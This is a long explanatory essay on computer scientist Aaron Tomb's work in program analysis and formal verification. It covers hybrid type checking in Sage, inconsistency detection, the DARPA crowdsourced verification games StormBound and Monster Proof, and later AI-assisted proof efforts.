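# Aaron Tomb's program analysis research and career at Galois

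## Aaron Tomb's career and the field he works in

Aaron Tomb is a computer scientist who builds tools that find errors in software or prove their absence. He spent more than a decade at Galois, a research company in Portland, Oregon, and later moved to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Programmers may know his name from the Software Analysis Workbench, an open-source tool for proving properties of compiled code, or from Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms. Readers interested in AI safety are more likely to know it from *Aaron Tomb on crowd-sourced formal verification*, a 2014 interview by Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. They discussed StormBound, an online game whose players help to verify software.

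### Testing a function and proving it correct

Tomb's field is program analysis, which means automatically examining a program to learn how it can behave. Static analysis does this without running the program. Most of the field's vocabulary can be explained with one small example, which Tomb (2017) presented at a conference in London in *Assuring Crypto Code with Automated Reasoning*. The function "find first set" takes a number stored as 32 bits and returns the position of the lowest 1 bit, counting from one at the right. If every bit is 0, it returns 0. For 12, which is 1100 in binary, it returns 3.

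Tomb gave two versions. The obvious one loops through the bits in order and stops at the first 1. The fast one halves the search at every step. It checks whether the lower sixteen bits are all 0, and if so it adds 16 to a count and shifts the number sixteen places to the right, which moves the upper half into the lower half's place. It then does the same with eight bits, four and two, and handles the last bit with a little arithmetic. Most programmers would quickly accept the loop as correct, but the fast version takes some thought to check. A mistake in any of its constants would produce wrong answers for only some inputs.

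So the loop can serve as the specification, the precise statement of what a program should do. The fast version must return what the loop returns for every input. A specification can also be a formula, or a text in a language like Cryptol, but somebody has to supply it. Tomb separates two families of tools by whether they need one. Most static analysis tools look for generic faults, such as misuse of the programming language, which they can find without any information about the code's purpose. Verification tools compare the code with a specification, so they can also catch a program that runs without trouble but computes the wrong thing.

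A tester would run both versions on some numbers, chosen or random, and compare the results. Leonardo de Moura (2025), who created the programming language Lean, quotes Edsger Dijkstra on the weakness of this method: "Testing can show the presence of bugs, but not their absence". Tomb thinks that testing every input is only just possible for a 32-bit number, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. It is infeasible for a 64-bit version, which has about 18 billion billion, and most real code is much bigger than this function.

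Formal verification replaces the trials with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification on every allowed input. Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* explains that the proof depends on assumptions about the environment the code runs in, such as how the operating system behaves and which inputs are reasonable.

To produce a proof, a tool first has to turn the code into mathematics. Symbolic execution does this by running the program on symbols that stand for all possible inputs. With the 32 unknown bits named b1 to b32, the loop yields a nested formula whose value is 1 if b1 is 1, otherwise 2 if b2 is 1, and so on, ending with 0 if every bit is 0. The fast version yields a formula that looks quite different but contains the same 32 symbols. Both formulas are finite because the loop runs at most 32 times.

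The remaining logical question is whether any choice of 0s and 1s for the bits makes the two formulas disagree. An automatic prover is a program that tries to answer such questions by itself. The usual kinds are SAT solvers, which work on formulas whose variables are true or false, and SMT solvers, which also handle arithmetic and other sorts of data. If no such choice of bits exists, the two versions agree on every input, which is all that exhaustive testing could have shown. If one exists, the prover returns it as a counterexample, a concrete input on which the code goes wrong.

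In Tomb's demonstration the 32-bit proof took 0.024 seconds. The 64-bit comparison failed almost as quickly, and the counterexample was the number whose only 1 is the top bit. The bug was in the loop, the version that had seemed obviously correct. To inspect each bit, the loop shifts the constant 1 to the left, but in C that constant is normally only 32 bits wide, too narrow to reach the upper half of a 64-bit number. The bug can matter only when the lower 32 bits of the input are all 0, which is true of about one input in four billion. Random tests would very probably have missed it, although a tester who thought to try the top bit alone would have caught it. Tomb widened the constant, and the proof then succeeded in 0.054 seconds. A proof of this kind establishes only that two descriptions agree, so when it fails, the error may be in either one, including the specification.

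A programmer could have guarded against the same mistake with an assertion, a condition that should hold whenever execution reaches a given point. Here, the assertion would be that the shift distance is less than 32 just before the shift. This always holds in the 32-bit function because the loop stops in time. But an analysis that tracks the loop counter only roughly may fail to prove it and give a false alarm, a warning about an error that cannot occur. The same warning would be correct for the unrepaired 64-bit function.

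A verification tool is sound if it never declares a faulty program correct. Most sound tools still raise false alarms. *Analysis Based Verification*, a presentation that draws on research at Carnegie Mellon University, defines a sound analysis as one with no false negatives, whose adverse verdicts may mean only "not sure". Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, because Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that no program can decide every interesting question about the behaviour of all other programs. A tool's designer must therefore either give up soundness, missing some errors but sparing users many false alarms, or keep it and ask users for help.

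Programmers usually help these tools by adding annotations, which are assertions and similar hints, to the source code. Tomb told Muehlhauser that writing annotations can take more effort than writing the program did, and that few people have the skill. He also said that a successful proof gives a high probability, not certainty, that the code has the desired properties, since verification tools can have bugs of their own.

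### Santa Cruz and Galois

Tomb earned his B.S., M.S. and Ph.D. in computer science at the University of California, Santa Cruz, according to his QCon London speaker biography. His academic work was on programming language theory and its use in making software more reliable, along with what the biography calls "a bit of subjective exploration into what makes languages pleasant to use".

Tomb joined Galois in 2007, according to Muehlhauser. He received his doctorate four years later, in 2011, according to *Aaron Tomb*, a speaker page from the International Cryptographic Module Conference (ICMC). His thesis was on finding inconsistent assumptions in source code. None of the biographies explains how he divided his time between the thesis and the company. The following year, Tomb and Flanagan (2012) presented *Detecting inconsistencies via universal reachability analysis* at a software testing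 conference.

Galois develops technology for making critical systems trustworthy, from cryptographic libraries to spacecraft engineering tools. It began in 1999 as a private company and now describes itself as employee-owned. The clients in Galois' *A History of Impact* are all part of the US government: the defence research agency DARPA, the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the intelligence community and NASA.

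The order of Tomb's titles at Galois is less clear than his dates there. In 2014 Muehlhauser introduced him as a Principal Investigator. By September 2015 Galois was calling him "research lead in Software Correctness", in a news item about his invited talk at SAT 2015, a conference on the theory and use of SAT solvers. The talk covered the properties of cryptographic code that such solvers could then handle. For his talk at QCon London in March 2017, his own slides give his title as "R&D Lead", while QCon London's *Formal Methods* gives it as "Research Lead, Software Correctness". These are most likely two names for one job.

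The ICMC biography gives Tomb another title, Principal Researcher, under the heading "Research Lead". Neither this biography nor the QCon one is dated, and the banner on the ICMC page advertises a later conference, so it is unclear when he held each title or whether the change was a promotion. It seems safest to treat the titles as overlapping labels for a senior research post.

In *From Testing to Proof using Symbolic Execution*, Tomb told prospective students of a workshop at the Strange Loop conference that he led projects in applied formal methods, with an emphasis on cryptographic software, and led the development of the Software Analysis Workbench. The ICMC page also lists Cryptol among his responsibilities. Both tools were collaborative efforts, and the acknowledgements in his 2017 slides list 42 other people.

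Tomb left Galois for Amazon around 2022. SPLASH's *Aaron Tomb*, his 2021 profile for a programming conference, lists Galois as his employer and links to a staff page there. Researchr's *Aaron Tomb*, his profile for the 2023 NASA Formal Methods symposium, lists Amazon Web Services. Researchers do not always update such profiles promptly, so even a range of 2021 to 2023 is approximate. His service to the field continued after the move, and Researchr lists him for 2023 as a member of the NASA symposium's programme committee and as chair of the committee for FTfJP, a workshop on formal techniques for Java-like programs.

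### Amazon Web Services

Much of Tomb's public work at Amazon concerns Dafny. Its designer, Leino (2024), describes it in *Writing Proofs in Dafny* as a Java-like language with support for specifications and proofs. The programmer writes the specification beside the code, and a verifier checks the code against it during development. Ecosyste.ms' *Dafny*, an undated tally of the language's public repository, lists 142 of 6,265 recorded changes as Tomb's.

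He had two papers at the Dafny workshop in January 2024. One was on generating tests and the other on brittleness, the tendency of a proof to fail after a seemingly harmless change to the program or the tools. In *Portfolio Solving for Dafny* (2024), Mugnier, McLaughlin and Tomb recommend giving each problem to several SMT solvers. They concede that this uses energy and network capacity and can endanger soundness, presumably because a bug in any one solver could let a false proof through. Tomb also co-wrote, with many others, *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* (2025), on using formal verification to safely change the AWS authorization engine, which AWS invokes a billion times a second. The author list doesn't show how much he contributed.

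Tomb's contributions to Strata, an open-source platform for building verification tools, begin in July 2025. Connecting N kinds of analysis to M programming languages separately takes N×M connections. Strata connects each language and each analysis to a single core language, which takes only N+M. De Moura, in *Lean*, calls it "Boogie/Dafny-style verification infrastructure" built in Lean. Boogie is the older intermediate language that Dafny relies on.

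Strata's introductory documentation does not mention Tomb. The evidence for his part is Exceeds AI (2026), a machine-written and rather promotional summary of his code contributions up to April 2026, which deserves some caution. Exceeds AI credits him with a reference document on the core language that covers two components, Lambda and Imperative. This matches Strata's published language definition, which has exactly those parts. The project continued after that summary, and Reservoir's *Strata* (2026), an entry in Lean's package index, lists a release from 16 October 2026.

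## Graduate research on types and error detection

Tomb's research at Santa Cruz dealt with what a checking tool should do when it cannot tell whether a program is correct. His adviser, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project, was Cormac Flanagan, who had faced this problem in ESC/Java, a checker for Java programs. Flanagan lists a Most Influential Paper award for that work on his web page, *Cormac Flanagan*. ESC/Java relied on an automatic prover, and the programmer could get a false alarm when the prover failed to find a proof. Tomb worked on three ways around this: putting off the check until the program runs, running the program to confirm each suspected error, and reporting only code that contradicts itself.

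### Hybrid type checking

A type describes the kind of value an expression produces, such as an integer or a string of text. A compiler that checks types in advance will reject a program that tries to multiply a string. Most languages have fairly coarse types. *Sage*, a 2006 workshop paper by Gronski, Knowles and colleagues, gives the example of a function that inverts a matrix. A programmer might declare nothing about its argument, or require an array of arrays of numbers, a rectangular array, a square array, or a square matrix that has an inverse. Java's types mostly can't specify more than an array of arrays of numbers.

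Sage is a programming language that can express all five. Jessica Gronski, Kenneth Knowles, Tomb and Flanagan designed it at Santa Cruz with Stephen Freund of Williams College. It has refinement types, which narrow a type by a condition. For example, {x : Int | x > 0} is the type of integers greater than zero. The condition can be any true-or-false expression in the language, so programmers can write conditions that no algorithm could settle in every case, and the compiler has to handle them.

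Knowles, Tomb and colleagues explain their solution in *Sage*, a longer report from May 2007, using the call (factorial t). The function factorial accepts only positive integers, a type they name Pos, and t is the expression passed to it as an argument. If t has the type of integers greater than five, the compiler has to show that x > 5 implies x > 0, which is easy, so it accepts the call unchanged. If t is a string or the number −1, the compiler rejects the program.

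In the remaining case, the compiler can neither prove nor refute that t is positive. It accepts the call but rewrites it as (factorial (⟨Pos⟩ t)). The added ⟨Pos⟩ is a cast, which here means a run-time check that the value of t is greater than zero. If the check fails, the program stops before calling factorial. This is hybrid type checking, which Flanagan had earlier worked out for a much simpler language.

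Even ordinary facts can go undecided. Sage's prototype used Simplify, the same prover as ESC/Java. Simplify handles multiplication only partially, so it cannot prove that x × x is never negative. In ESC/Java, a failure like this could cause a false alarm. Cayenne, another language with very expressive types, limits the compiler's work and rejects the program when it reaches that limit. In the x × x case, Sage inserts a cast that will always succeed, so the correct program still runs, only slightly slower.

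The Sage prototype could in principle reject a correct program, although Gronski and colleagues claim that hybrid type checking produces error messages only for programs that are provably wrong. For formulas that only add and compare integers, the prototype treated Simplify's failure to find a proof as a refutation. That is safe only if Simplify can prove every true formula of this kind, and Knowles and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot. They planned to replace Simplify.

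The group also proved three theorems about the language, assuming that the prover satisfies seven stated rules. First, the program the compiler produces, including its casts, is well-typed no matter how many questions the compiler leaves undecided. Second, each step of execution preserves a program's type. Third, a well-typed program can get stuck only at a failed cast. Given the seven rules, factorial will never receive zero or a negative number.

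The theorems do not guarantee that the compiler will find a mistake before the program runs. Sage accepts some faulty programs and stops them at run time, so it is not sound in the sense that a verification tool is. A compiler that left every question undecided would also satisfy the theorems, but it would catch nothing before run time. Only measurement can show how much Sage settles at compile time.

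#### Learning from failed checks

A failed cast contains useful information, and Sage keeps it in a database. Knowles and colleagues illustrate this with a login function that puts a user's name and password into a database query. The query counts the customers with that name and password, and the login succeeds if the count is above zero. An attacker can type "admin --" as the name. Two hyphens begin a comment in the query language SQL, so the database ignores the rest of the line, including the password check.

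To prevent this, the programmer can require both arguments to have the type Name, a refinement of strings that allows only letters and digits. Passing arbitrary user input straight to the login function is then a type error, but to prove it the compiler would have to show that the programmer's own text-matching function rejects at least one string. Sage cannot do that, so it inserts casts. When somebody enters "admin --", the cast fails and the program halts before it sends the query.

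Sage then records "admin --" as a counterexample showing that not every string is a Name. The next time anyone compiles the program, the compiler finds this entry and rejects the call. It also lists other programs it compiled on the same assumption. The lookup needs an exact match, so Sage first renames variables and drops irrelevant ones to make a match more likely.

The idea is attractive because one user's failure could expose the same mistake in many programs. It also means that a program can compile one day and fail to compile the next, even though nobody has changed it. Knowles and colleagues left open how to fit this into ordinary development and had not yet measured how much the database helps.

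#### What the group measured

Tomb and his colleagues measured how often the compiler reaches a decision by testing Sage on eight example programs totaling 1,221 lines, including arithmetic functions, search trees, a sorting routine and an interpreter for a tiny language. Compiling these required 5,087 checks of whether one type fits within another. Sage left 125 of the checks undecided without the prover, about 2.5 percent, and 14 with it. Seven of the programs took under ten seconds each on a 2006-era desktop processor, and the eighth took about eighteen.

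The prover settled all 111 open questions in five programs, which dealt with numbers, lists and ordered data, but none of the 14 in the other three. Eleven of those 14 came from the interpreter, two from a program that matches text patterns, and one from a version of the C function printf, whose arguments depend on a piece of text. The small number left unsettled therefore reflects the choice of examples as well as the strength of the method. A collection with more text processing would probably have needed more run-time checks.

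All eight programs were correctly typed, so the test did not measure how well Sage catches errors. But the report also describes two deliberate mistakes in the search tree code. One replaces "less than" with "less than or equal to", and the other puts a subtree in the wrong place. Sage reports both at compile time, whereas a conventional type checker would accept them. These hand-picked examples only illustrate error detection, and the group left proper measurements on faulty programs and on larger programs to future work. The 2006 workshop paper contains the same table of results, so the longer report added no new measurements of this kind.

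#### Objects that change

Earlier in 2006, *Hybrid Types, Invariants, and Refinements For Imperative Objects*, by Flanagan, Freund and Tomb, had applied hybrid checking to Hoop, an idealised language with objects whose contents can change. Hoop lets a programmer attach a condition to a whole object, for example that the second number in a pair is never smaller than the first. If a condition could depend on changeable data, an update elsewhere in the program could silently break it, so Hoop forbids conditions from reading such data. Because no check can try an object's methods on every possible argument, Hoop wraps the object and checks the arguments and results of each call as it happens. Flanagan and colleagues proved much the same guarantees as for Sage. They did no experiments, and presented the work as a foundation for later use in languages such as Java.

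### Confirming errors by running the program

Using Sage means adopting a new language and writing precise types. In 2007, the year he joined Galois, Tomb also published a tool for existing Java code with Guillaume Brat and Willem Visser, who had both worked at NASA's Ames Research Center. The tool, described in *Variably interprocedural program analysis for runtime error detection* (Tomb, Brat and Visser, 2007), looked for errors that make a running program fail, such as reading past the end of an array, violating an assertion, or using a null reference (one that refers to no object).

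Suppose a Java method reads element i of an n-element array without checking that i is in range. Symbolic execution shows that the method will fail if i is at least n. A solver then looks for numbers that satisfy this condition, such as i = 5 and n = 5, and the tool runs the code with those values. The programmer sees a warning only if Java raises the expected error.

The user can limit how deeply the tool follows calls from one method into another. The user can also set the tool to stop exploring a path when the list of conditions grows too long or the path has revisited an instruction too often. Without such a limit, the tool could explore a loop forever. Because of these limits, the tool can miss errors, and it does not prove that a program has none.

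Tomb and colleagues tested it on benchmark programs from earlier research and on real systems of a few thousand to 50,000 lines. It found every known error in the benchmarks and some previously unreported ones. On the industrial code, it reported an average of eight errors per thousand lines. Following calls more deeply made little difference to the number of errors it reported, and they concluded that examining one method at a time seemed adequate for errors of this kind.

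Eight per thousand lines is a lot, about 400 in a 50,000-line system. The run confirms that a piece of code fails on some input, but not that the rest of the program ever supplies that input. If every caller of the array method already checks i, the method fails when the tool runs it by itself but never when a user runs the program. A programmer might still want to know about the failure, but probably less urgently than about a crash that customers can trigger.

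#### How far to follow the calls

Nanda and Sinha disputed the conclusion about call depth in *Accurate Interprocedural Null-Dereference Analysis for Java*, a 2009 paper from IBM's research laboratory in India, noting that Tomb's experiments followed calls to a depth of only two. Their tool, Xylem, works backwards from each use of a reference, through as many methods as necessary, to check whether the reference could be null. Some of the nulls it traced had passed through more than fifteen methods.

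Nanda and Sinha's best evidence comes from running Xylem in two modes on Ant, a widely used program for building Java software. Xylem reported 16 errors when it examined each method separately and 86 when it followed calls between methods. They inspected the 86 by hand and judged only four to be false alarms. The count exaggerates the number of separate mistakes, because one null can cause errors in several places, and the 86 reports trace back to 32 origins. Even so, a tool that examines one method at a time misses most of these errors.

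Nanda and Sinha say that their results contradict Tomb's conclusion for null references. The measurements are compatible, because going from one method to a depth of two may add very little even though going to fifteen adds a great deal. Tomb's data supported the claim about shallow depths, but not the broader suggestion that analyzing one method at a time is enough. Nanda and Sinha compared Xylem with the checkers FindBugs and JLint but did not run Tomb's tool, so nobody knows how many of the 86 errors it would have found.

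Running the code to confirm an error gives the programmer an input that reproduces the failure. It would have prevented few false alarms on Ant, where Xylem was wrong only four times in 86. It should help more with errors that depend on arithmetic, such as bad array positions. Xylem looks only for null references, and Nanda and Sinha give an example in which it raises a false alarm because it has no solver for arithmetic. Their evidence favours following the calls when looking for null references.

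### Code that contradicts itself

Some values come from code that Xylem cannot examine, such as a library function. If the program tests such a value for null before using it, Xylem assumes that the value may be null. Programmers rarely test for something they believe impossible, so the test suggests that the programmer thought a null value was possible. A later use without a test conflicts with that belief. Tomb wrote his doctoral thesis, *Program Inconsistency Detection: Universal reachability analysis and conditional slicing*, on conflicts of this sort.

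Dawson Engler and colleagues introduced inconsistency checking in 2001. *Static Error Detection using Semantic Inconsistency Inference* (Dillig, Dillig and Aiken, 2007) gave it a more formal basis and tested it on over eight million lines of C, including the whole Linux kernel. The analyser, which was unsound, also used a more conventional search that follows nulls from their source. It found over 600 previously unknown errors in the use of null pointers, the great majority through inconsistency checking.

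Tomb and Flanagan wanted a method that could also verify programs. They built theirs on the weakest precondition, a standard idea in program verification. For a piece of code S and a condition Q, the weakest precondition is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees S will run without error and leave Q true. If S sets x to y + 1 and Q is x > 0, the weakest precondition is y + 1 > 0. Leino (2004), in *Efficient weakest preconditions*, uses the same idea to explain the formulas that ESC/Java passed to its prover.

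The following C function shows how a weakest precondition can expose an inconsistency. The pointer p is the address of a number in memory, and \*p is the number. If p is null, it doesn't point to a number, so using \*p normally crashes the program.

```
void show(int *p) {
    if (p != NULL)
        *p = 0;
    print(*p);
}
```

The calculation goes backwards from the end, and the only requirement is that nothing crashes. The last line needs p ≠ null. The "if" creates two cases, and both have to be safe. When p is not null, the function sets the number to 0 and goes on to print it, which is fine. When p is null, the function skips the assignment and reaches the last line, which again needs p ≠ null. As a formula, the two cases are:

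(p ≠ null ⇒ p ≠ null) and (p = null ⇒ p ≠ null)

The left half is always true and the right half is true only if p is not null, so the weakest precondition of the whole function is p ≠ null.

This result alone does not justify a warning. A function consisting only of the last line would have the same weakest precondition, as would many correct functions whose callers never pass null. But this function also tests whether p is null, which suggests that the programmer expected it could be. No caller can make the function succeed in that case, because the last line requires p not to be null. Either the test is unnecessary or the last line is a bug, and a tool can report the conflict without knowing anything about the callers.

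According to their paper's abstract, Tomb and Flanagan's analysis can fully verify a closed program, one with no missing code. The weakest precondition helps explain why. With the whole program available, the tool can trace the requirement p ≠ null back to every call to the function and use the prover to check whether it holds there. If all such requirements hold from the program's start, none of the errors the tool checks for can occur.

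With a library, by contrast, the callers may not exist yet. The tool then cannot determine whether p ≠ null will hold, so it can report only conflicts that remain whatever the callers do. It would not report a function that uses p without testing it, even if some future caller passes null. Missing specifications have a similar effect, as does a prover that cannot decide every formula. In these cases Tomb and Flanagan offer the method as a way to find bugs with few false alarms. The abstract gives no false alarm rate, which would depend partly on whether an unnecessary test counts as a false alarm.

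Later researchers worked on making the same approach faster. Schwartz-Narbonne, Schäf and colleagues, in *Conflict-Directed Graph Coverage*, call a statement inconsistent if no run of the program that passes through it can end properly. By this definition, the inconsistent part of the C function is the path that skips the assignment. They found a real case in Bouncy Castle, a cryptographic library. A method for comparing two objects checked whether a certain field was null in both and, if so, went on to use the field, so comparing two such objects would always crash. The researchers fixed the bug.

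Most detectors of this family translate a function into a logical formula and use a solver to find a path that runs to the end. They mark every statement on that path as consistent, exclude the path, and repeat the search. Any statements still unmarked when the solver finds no more paths are inconsistent. A large function can have an enormous number of paths, and the solver may be unable to search them efficiently. Schwartz-Narbonne and colleagues separate choosing a path from checking whether it can run. When a path turns out to be impossible, their algorithm finds the few statements that conflict and rules out every other path that contains them all.

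They tried this on six open-source Java projects with more than a million lines of code. With a ten-minute limit per method, their earlier tool, Joogie, ran out of time on 61 methods, and the new algorithm on 23. They write that the algorithm could extend earlier detectors based on deductive verification, which include Tomb and Flanagan's. But the experiment compared only the speed of two tools built to find exactly the same inconsistencies, so it doesn't show how many real bugs Tomb and Flanagan's detector would have found in the same code.

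## StormBound, a game for verifying software

Tomb's thesis was about what a tool can report about a function without information on how other code will use it. Proving the function safe requires that information, which people usually supply by writing annotations. Tomb considered this slow, specialised work the main obstacle to verifying ordinary software.

*Lessons Learned in Game Development for Crowdsourced Software Formal Verification*, an August 2015 paper by Dean, Guarino and colleagues, gives a rough estimate of the shortage of experts. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, which has about 9,000 lines of code, took 11 person-years, not counting nine spent building tools. At that rate, verifying the 8.9 million lines of the Linux kernel of January 2008 would take about 11,000 person-years, or nearly three years for the world's estimated 4,000 formal methods experts if they did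 nothing else. Linux grew by another 4.5 million lines in that time. The seL4 proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do. The estimate is therefore probably too high for simpler properties, such as never writing outside an array, but there were still clearly too few experts.

DARPA responded with the Crowd Sourced Formal Verification programme (CSFV). According to DARPA's *Crowd Sourced Formal Verification*, the aim was to find out whether large numbers of non-experts could verify software faster and more cheaply than conventional methods. In December 2013 the programme opened Verigames, a website with five free games from five teams. Galois made one of them, StormBound, with the game studio voidALPHA, and named Tomb and his colleague Jef Bell as the project's contacts. Aaron Cammarata, voidALPHA's chief creative officer, later wrote up the results with Tomb.

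### From recorded data to a proof

Bell described the method in a blog post that Muehlhauser quotes. The team decides which properties of a C program it wants to prove, then selects the points in the code where they must hold. The verification tool often needs extra facts about the variables at these points that are hard to identify. So the team runs the program many times, in situations meant to resemble real use, and the system records the data in memory whenever execution reaches a selected point. The records from each point make up one level of the game.

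Suppose a C function copies the items of a message into an array. The message has n items, the array has room for "size" items, and a loop writes item number i, counting up from zero. The selected point is just before the write. An invented set of records might look like this:

| Record | i | n | size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| 5 | 11 | 12 | 16 |

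In every row, i is less than n and n is less than size. A StormBound player would see patterns of magical energy instead of these numbers, and cast spells to describe what the patterns had in common. Each spell became an assertion, such as i < n or n < size. The system combined the assertions from all the level's players and passed them to Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C programs.

The write is safe if i < size, which follows from the two assertions together. Frama-C can prove i < n from the function itself, because the loop stops when i reaches n. But n < size depends on the callers, so it has to hold at every call. The team used Frama-C's WP plugin for this step, according to *Reflections on Industrial Use of Frama-C*, a 2018 talk by Galois researchers Kiniry and Zimmerman. WP stands for weakest precondition, the calculation Tomb and Flanagan had used to find inconsistencies.

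The proof is necessary because the records cover only those runs. A message can fill the array exactly, making n equal to size, so the assertion n < size is false even though all five rows satisfy it. Another player might propose n ≤ size, which is also enough to make the write safe. But if the program never checks message length, an attacker could send 1,000 items, which would make this assertion false too. Ordinary runs would be unlikely to include such a message.

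A failed proof can mean that a player guessed wrong, that some other assertion is missing, or that the code has a bug. A wrong guess wastes computing time, but it can't make a faulty program pass verification as long as the final proof relies only on assertions Frama-C has proved.

### What the players achieved

When Muehlhauser interviewed Tomb in May 2014, thousands of people had played StormBound and described over 100,000 patterns. Tomb said the assertions were mostly simple and "likely discoverable using automated techniques". Some were useful, he said, but the players had missed others that a complete proof would need, partly because the first version of the game let them express only a limited range of assertions.

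Cammarata and Tomb published fuller figures in their part of the paper by Dean and colleagues. The game was tried by 10,650 people, over two-thirds of them in the first three weeks, and hardly anyone played after June 2014. Only 2,048 people finished the sixth tutorial, when players began to contribute to the verification. Players produced 142,711 valid assertions in about 2,900 hours.

The code was about 300,000 lines long. At the start, automated tools could do about 19 percent of the verification work. Improvements to the tools during the programme added 15 percentage points, and the players added another 15, which left about half the work undone. These figures count properties proved in isolation, not across the whole code base. In the example, this would presumably mean proving the write safe whenever n ≤ size, without proving that every caller keeps to that limit.

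So the players added about as much to what the project's tools could do as improvements to the tools did. But Cammarata and Tomb write that StormBound used little automated solving, and that they discovered how to automate some kinds of solution as the work went on. Better tools could probably have done some of the players' work, as Tomb had suspected in 2014. Cammarata and Tomb do not compare costs, which would have to include the cost of making the game.

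Much of the players' effort went into assertions that were true but useless. In the table above, for example, size is always a multiple of eight, which could well be true in every run but does not help show that i < size. StormBound could not show players whether an assertion would help, because finding out could take days, so some players scored a lot of points for useless answers. Route Fifty (2015), a news site for state and local government, called CSFV "very successful" and reported DARPA's count of hundreds of thousands of annotations from all the games. StormBound's results suggest that such a count is a poor measure of progress.

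StormBound's fantasy setting also frustrated players. The designers had hidden the mathematics to avoid putting people off, but players wanted to know what the things on the screen really were. Most played to contribute to science, although many skipped the tutorials and then complained that they didn't understand the game.

### Monster Proof

Galois and voidALPHA released their second game, Monster Proof, in May 2015. It showed players the mathematics, with cartoon monsters as the symbols. Each level began with a weakest precondition that the player had to prove by applying fixed rules. In a deliberately trivial example from Cammarata and Tomb, the player must prove a < c and already knows that b < c. The player can complete the argument by proposing a < b, which the verification system can then try to prove.

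This design borrowed from interactive theorem provers, programs that check a proof as an expert builds it step by step. Players could see the goal and knew at once whether they had reached it. Some levels had no solution, possibly because the code was faulty, so a player could bet that a level was unsolvable, and anyone who later solved it won the bet. After three reports that a level was unsolvable, the team set it aside for an expert.

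In voidALPHA (2015), a press release for the launch, Cammarata said the new game was producing "more results in less time", but gave no figures. Charles River Analytics, which ran the Verigames site and evaluated the games, gave a more independent assessment in its final report, *Crowd Sourced Formal Verification* (2016). Its reviewers found Monster Proof's puzzles satisfying to solve, but thought the real levels were far harder than the tutorials. The formulas could be overwhelming, and the version they reviewed had no undo button. According to play records, people who ignored the game's tools tended to struggle and leave. Players generally did not complete more levels per session as they gained experience.

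Charles River Analytics also paid members of TopCoder, an online community of programmers, to look for bugs in the games while playing real levels. They completed 4,503 levels of Monster Proof, though that number does not show how much code they helped verify. Three other teams offered their puzzles on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and got more work done in less time than they had with the games. Charles River Analytics concluded that paid crowdsourcing worked better than the games.

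The company had also hoped to learn the best volunteers' strategies and perhaps automate them. But the top players seemed to have contributed more than others simply because they had played more. The company observed only a few people, and the two it studied most closely specialised in other teams' games. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that players would bring an intuition that software lacked.

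The best evidence for the games comes from a small experiment that the University of Washington's team ran on Hadoop, a widely used system for processing large amounts of data. One developer started with unannotated code and needed 45 minutes to add the 23 necessary annotations and check them. Another started with the game's results and needed four minutes, because the annotations were already correct. With only one developer in each condition, the exact ratio means little. The times also leave out the hours players spent, so the experiment shows that the game saved experts time, but not that it reduced the total work.

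Dean and colleagues, who included people from all five teams, judged the first round of games a "mixed success". The Verigames site stopped hosting the games in November 2015, and its replacement page linked to three teams' games but not to Monster Proof. By 2018, Kiniry and Zimmerman reported that Galois's clients rarely asked for the kind of verification Frama-C does best. The company's main tools for such work were Cryptol and the more automated SAW.

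### Heartbleed and a ten-year forecast

In the rest of the interview, Tomb discussed what formal verification could do for software security. He gave no view on AI risk or alignment, although MIRI published the interview.

Muehlhauser asked whether formal verification would have caught Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that had become public the month before. A computer could send OpenSSL a message that overstated its own length. OpenSSL sent back as many bytes as the stated length, including whatever lay next to the message in memory, such as passwords. Tomb answered that a sound tool able to rule out undefined behaviour in C, such as Frama-C, would have failed to prove OpenSSL safe. Undefined behaviour means operations that the language gives no meaning, like reading past the end of an array. The failure would have shown roughly where a bug was, but not necessarily what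 was wrong.

This is correct, but without enough annotations, the same tool would also have failed to prove a corrected OpenSSL safe, and the warning about Heartbleed could have been one among many false alarms. Tomb made much the same point when he called the need for annotations "the key complication". Heartbleed also shows why recorded runs are not enough. In ordinary traffic, the claimed length matches the real one, so a StormBound player could easily have proposed that the two are always equal. Frama-C could not have proved this, because OpenSSL did not check it.

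Muehlhauser then asked how widely crowdsourced verification might apply in five to ten years. Tomb called his answer very speculative and only his own opinion. One possible result was a new interface that made experts more efficient with interactive theorem provers. Another, which he found more exciting, was a system that would let non-experts try to prove "essentially any mathematical theorem" by recognising patterns and applying a few fairly simple rules. The main unknown was whether players without mathematical training could develop enough intuition. He was more hopeful about basic security properties, whose proofs are often much less intricate than those mathematicians work on.

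No game of this kind had come into general use when the ten years ended in May 2024. AI has since started to take over the work that StormBound gave to players. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes a tool that uses language models to add the annotations a verifier needs. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published by Anthropic in October, reported that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

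These results come much closer to CSFV's goal than anything the games produced, but they don't cover everything the libraries can do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs concern 239 small test programs that pass input to the libraries. The proofs show that, within a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, these programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion on any input under 64 megabytes. Code that the test programs never reach could still contain a bug like Heartbleed.

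AI has also made progress on Tomb's more ambitious possibility. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Claude wrote largely autonomously in 11 days. Tomb was right that computer-checked proof would become much more accessible, but wrong to expect that people would supply the pattern recognition while software checked their work.

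The underlying method is still to guess and then check. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a language model can safely produce nonsense when writing proofs, because the proof checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. StormBound's players could also guess wrong safely, but they often had to wait days to learn whether an assertion had helped, and most of them soon left.

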